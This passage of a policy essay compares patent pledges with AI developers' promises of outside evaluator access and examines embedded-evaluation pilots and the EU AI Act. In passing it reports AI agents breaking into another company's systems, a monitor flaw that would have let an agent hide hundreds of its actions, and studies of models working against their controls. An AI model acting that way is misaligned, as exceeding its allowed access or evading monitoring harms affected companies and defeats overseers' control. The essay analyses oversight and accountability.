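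Contreras and colleagues attribute the difference to governance, the details of the commitments and recruiting effort. LOT asked relatively little of a company, which could still enforce its patents against competitors as long as it kept them. The Defensive Patent License asked members to license all their patents to one another for free, so a company with valuable patents had much more to lose by joining it than by joining LOT. It also had no dedicated staff to promote it.

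LOT's members also didn't need to learn a new technology or build anything. They wanted protection from lawsuits over products they already made, which a legal promise could provide. Pledges work best in this situation. The membership figures show that companies found LOT attractive, but they don't measure how many lawsuits it prevented.

| Arrangement | What owners offered | Help for users | What owners gained | Evidence of success |
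|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-Patent Commons | Patents outside their main business | A poorly organised website | Some publicity | No detectable rise in citations |
| Open COVID Pledge | Large portfolios, mostly digital, for a limited time | A ready-made public licence | Goodwill, at little cost | Examples, but no count of users |
| C-TAP | Patents, know-how and data, mostly from public bodies | Technology transfer, with too few staff | Little that large vaccine makers wanted | Six licences |
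| Medicines Patent Pool | Important drug patents, for developing countries | Staff who negotiate and find manufacturers | Sometimes royalties, while keeping richer markets | Much more licensing and somewhat higher sales |
| LOT Network | A promise about who may acquire their patents | Little needed | Protection from patent lawsuits | 180 members by late 2017 |
| Defensive Patent License | Free licences to other members | Little management or promotion | Similar protection, at a higher price | Few members |

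Nobody assigned these features at random, so the table can't show which mattered most. The Medicines Patent Pool had negotiators and buyers with funding, but it also had products that millions of people needed and an established generic industry that could make them. The Eco-Patent Commons might have disappointed its founders even with a large staff, because it had few patents anyone wanted. LOT suggests a scheme can work without buyers if its members benefit directly.

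### Where AI is different

Safety software avoids many of the problems of the Eco-Patent Commons, because a university group that downloads Inspect gets a working tool with instructions. Use of open-source software is also easier to track, because users report faults and contribute improvements. OpenAI's patent pledge, which comes without technical help, resembles the Eco-Patent Commons more closely.

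Model access is more like the missing vaccines. The university group already knows which models to test and how to test them. If a developer gave it an account with the filters off, the group could start work within days, without the long training that a vaccine factory needs. The main barrier is the developer's unwillingness to provide that account. Money, conditions on government contracts or a law might change that, but a better website or a clearer public licence would change little.

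An organisation like the Medicines Patent Pool could negotiate access for many evaluators at once, but AI developers would be harder to persuade than drug companies. A drug company can license its patents for poorer countries and still charge high prices in richer ones. A developer can't confine the results of a safety test to one region, because a report published in one country is just as embarrassing in others. Generic manufacturers also have no particular reason to criticise the company that licensed them, whereas an evaluator's job includes publishing the developer's faults. In return for access, the negotiator could offer developers shared costs and advance notice of findings.

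Evaluators also have no equivalent of the donors who buy HIV drugs. A licensed manufacturer can expect to cover its costs by selling pills, but the university group has nothing to sell, so it would depend on a fund such as the one Koivula and Tlaie propose.

Slow negotiation is a further difficulty for AI. Two years of negotiation over an HIV drug may still be worthwhile because its patent lasts many years, but an AI developer might replace its model twice in that time. The negotiator would therefore have to secure access to future models as well as current ones.

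## What AI companies promised, and what access followed

In other industries, companies tended to share the rights they valued least. AI developers highly value control over their models, yet since 2023 they have promised outsiders several kinds of access. Some of these promises are specific enough to compare with what the companies did afterwards.

### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders attack their models to find faults, share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect their models' weights, and reward people who report flaws.

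Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. They searched documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and news reports. A company scored a point for a question only if its documents showed that the answer was yes.

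The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple came last with 13 per cent (four points). The companies did worst on the three questions about protecting their weights, which covered whether a company had security practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and restricted access to staff who needed it. The average on these questions was 17 per cent. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

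A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they guard against theft by their own staff. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that some of the companies mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

Four questions covered whether a company shared information with other companies, whether it shared information with governments, whether there was a forum for doing so, and whether that forum shared information on risks. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, each at least 60 per cent. Membership presumably raised their scores on the questions about forums, so part of this result may follow from how the study defined success. The study's cut-off was also about three months before the Forum's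 members signed their agreement to share warnings. A point for having a forum is therefore weak evidence of how much information passed through it.

The questions on outside testing are also easy to satisfy. One is whether outsiders attack the company's models to find faults, and two are about rewards for reporting flaws. Under yes-or-no scoring, a company that lets a contractor try the finished product for two days can earn the same point as one that opens an unreleased model to outsiders for two months. The university group could not tell from the study's scores which company would give it an account with the filters off.

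It is also hard to tell whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI recruited outside experts to attack GPT-4 and described their work in March 2023, four months before it made its commitments. One of the study's search methods looked for actions since the start of that year, so companies could apparently earn points for work that predated their commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

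### Google and the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before deployment, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They would be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justified. They would also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders took part in assessing risks.

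Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and called it experimental. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one in late April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. They argued that a model is deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls it, so the safety information was due in March. They also objected that Google had said too little about which outsiders had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

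The wording leaves room for both positions. It requires an assessment before deployment, but it sets no date for publishing the results and doesn't say whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Google's reply doesn't settle the matter, because outsiders can test a model before or after release. The critics have the stronger argument about the commitment's purpose, because people use safety information to decide whether to rely on a model, and it is much less useful to them a month after they have started. But that purpose doesn't establish a deadline, and a promise to publish on the first day that anyone outside the company could use the model would have avoided most of the dispute.

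The Seoul text commits companies to even less on access. Because it includes the words "if at all", a company that admitted no outside testers could comply by saying so.

### The pledge of September 2026

The promises of September 2026 went much further. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this. He called it "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

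OpenAI began to narrow this down ten days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 29 September, OpenAI also signed the White House Accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Accord's promise of outside audits is weaker than Altman's pledge, because a company can have its internal controls audited without giving anyone employee-level access.

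OpenAI had by then tried something like embedding. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit evaluator, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the computers they used never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

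That is a good result for three weeks' work by two people, and it suggests why depth of access matters. Nobody with only a customer account could have found a flaw in a monitor that customers never see. But the public learned less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

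The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, was more rushed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that three outside researchers at first had two days on site, and six in total by the end. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they acknowledged was worse than people's.

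### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a joint commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three maintain that neither Korbak nor Balesni went beyond his job in dealing with outsiders. They say the company was still writing its rules for the investigation during the investigation itself, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

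Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked for that access to be removed, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI disputed that the dismissals were linked to contact with evaluators. The letter gives one side's account, and outsiders can't judge it without the company's records. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed has a strong reason to avoid all of them. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their departure to end its work with METR or limit evaluators' access.

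Balesni later said that during his last week at the company, evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in access. As thezvi quotes him, he asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

### Four agreements

OpenAI continued working with METR, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The table combines the terms Transluce published with those reported by thezvi and in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). METR will examine reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for results.

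| Evaluator | Main question | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models work against the controls meant to restrain them? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, some staff | OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | One training run; a second study, of monitoring, has no agreed scope yet |
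| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour good enough? | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | Training runs, examined with Goodfire's own tools | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom within its subject, since it can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also argued in October that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.

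Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions they will examine: whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Someone with access only to the finished product could not answer the last two questions.

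OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. According to NPR, if anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps when Apollo knows whom it wants to question, but not when an employee wants to raise a concern without managers hearing about it first.

The rule on publishing what employees say is more unusual. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that the monitor was off for two weeks in August, Apollo can publish this only after establishing it independently, perhaps from the logs, or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, which are real risks when visitors interpret casual remarks. But it also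 lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of Apollo's report if the records don't show it.

Transluce's terms are described in the most detail. Its staff start in early December, after OpenAI has checked each of them for security risks and conflicts of interest. They may ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing power and lends Transluce devices and desks.

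Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted findings. This matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce can't publish anything about those, even if they show the worst behaviour it finds.

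Goodfire looks less like an outside check. Its staff will help OpenAI debug its training and correct unwanted behaviour, and thezvi thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, and its work is useful if it makes models safer. But Goodfire is badly placed to tell the public whether a model is safe when it has helped to fix that model.

### How far this is from an employee's access

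Transluce said in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An OpenAI employee can read the company's internal Slack messages and informally ask any colleague a question. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor has Slack access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She values such conversations because they show evaluators what they have failed to ask about. According to thezvi, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

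OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both points are fair. An evaluator with four months' access to OpenAI's training records can learn a great deal that no outsider could have in 2024. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and the agreements provide only deep access to selected material.

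Anthropic made the promise first, but its progress is harder to judge. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* says that the idea came from Anthropic and that OpenAI seems to be the first company to act on it. That may be a little unfair to Anthropic, since METR evidently learned something important about its internal work. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models, and NPR reports that it alarmed people in the field. But neither that assessment, which covered one subject, nor OpenAI's four pilots amount to the standing access for embedded evaluators that Amodei described.

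### Why the access fell short

Three weaknesses of pledges could explain, alone or together, why companies gave less access than they promised. The wording may be too vague for anyone to show that the company broke the pledge. The pledge may name no recipient, so nobody in particular has reason to insist on it. The consequences of breaking it may also be too small to deter the company.

Suppose that employee-like access would cost a developer $5 million in staff time and risk to its secrets, and that a proven breach of its promise would cost it $10 million in lost business. The wording is vague, so critics who tried to prove a breach would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. No recipient is named, so there is only a 50 per cent chance that anybody tries. The expected cost of breaking the promise is then

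0.4 × 0.5 × $10 million = $2 million,

and a developer that cared only about money would break it. The table shows what happens if precise wording raises the first probability to 90 per cent, a named recipient raises the second to 90 per cent, or a law adds a $20 million fine.

| Change to the pledge | Expected cost of breaking it | More than the $5 million cost of access? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | No |
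| Named recipient | $3.6 million | No |
| Precise wording | $4.5 million | No |
| Precise wording and named recipient | $8.1 million | Yes |
| Fine only | $6 million | Yes |

In this example, neither better wording nor a named recipient is enough alone. A large enough fine works even if the promise is poorly worded, though a court might refuse to impose the fine if it couldn't interpret the promise.

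Vague wording accounts for much of the difficulty in judging whether companies kept the earlier promises. Wang and colleagues had to write their own test for each White House commitment because the text didn't define what would count as keeping it, and Google could cite the wording of the Seoul text in its defense. OpenAI's promise was easier to judge. "Employee-like" is somewhat imprecise, but a journalist, a former employee and one of the evaluators each compared it with the agreements and reached the same conclusion. Altman's pledge is vague mainly about timing. He set no date, so OpenAI can describe the pilots as a step toward fulfilling it.

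The pledge named no recipient, which seems to have mattered between September and November. No evaluator could show that the pledge was made to it, so each had to negotiate its own terms with a company that could choose another evaluator. Transluce accepted less than Altman had offered, and in return its agreement with OpenAI gave it a start date, a list of materials and a committee to complain to.

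The most convincing explanation for the remaining gap is that falling short brings little penalty. Critics pointed out the gap within a day of the announcement, and OpenAI received bad publicity but, as far as anyone can tell, no other penalty. Either it thought deeper access would hurt it more than the criticism, or it wasn't ready to give that access. The second is plausible. Reuters reported in October that AI companies fear evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and a company that has never had outsiders working in its offices may sensibly begin with a few people and a short list of files.

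People who see pledges as a useful first step can point to progress. METR (2025) reviewed the safety tests that OpenAI ran before it released the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025. METR made 17 recommendations, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared that October. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood saw internal systems but couldn't independently disclose redactions. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions weaken their conclusions, so readers can know when to give a reassuring report less weight.

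It is less clear that the pledge caused this. The summer pilot ended a month before Altman spoke, and the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under pressure to give outsiders access. The pledge did give critics and former employees a standard to hold the company to, but its value as a first step depends on whether OpenAI takes further steps. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, covering more models and including information on how test results affect release decisions. If that happens as planned, the patient view will be much better supported than it is now.

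### What a law can compel

Australia's government plans to make independent evaluation compulsory by law. It had some reason not to rely on companies' promises, since ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face attack. The government has not yet published a draft bill, so it is unclear which evaluators would have a right of access, how deep that access would go, or what penalty a company would face for refusing.

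Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or if the model may pose risks across the EU. The Commission can request access, including to source code, through an API or by other technical means. It must give reasons and set a deadline. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

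| | Altman's pledge | Transluce's agreement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can insist on access | Nobody in particular | Transluce | The European Commission |
| Depth | "Employee-like" | Listed materials, with more on request | API, source code and other technical means |
| Deadline | None | Six weeks from early December | Set in each request |
| If the company refuses | Bad publicity | Complaint to a board committee, and a public account | A fine |

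The Act therefore fixes all three weaknesses of a pledge, but only for the Commission. The university group can't invoke it. The Commission could appoint the group as an expert or adopt its test, but the group would then be working on the Commission's question under the Commission's secrecy rules. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and largely exempts research and testing before that. Transluce's six-week contract gives it access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the Commission might have trouble demanding access to such a model.

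A legal duty works best for things an official can name in a letter, such as a model, a file or a date. It works less well for the kind of help that made the summer pilot productive. Someone at OpenAI had to explain how the monitor was built before two visitors could find its flaws in three weeks. A company that resents an inspection can hand over a million lines of code on the last permitted day and answer only what it is asked. It can supply a model with the filters off without mentioning that it uses a different version internally. Fines can punish lies and missed deadlines, but inspectors won't ask for a record they don't know exists.

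A law could reduce this dependence by protecting employees who speak to evaluators without their managers' permission. It could also require companies to keep the records evaluators need to examine past training runs. Neither measure would make a reluctant engineer helpful, but companies that know the law can force them to give access may prefer to agree terms with an evaluator they respect. Those agreements might then offer more than OpenAI's did in November.
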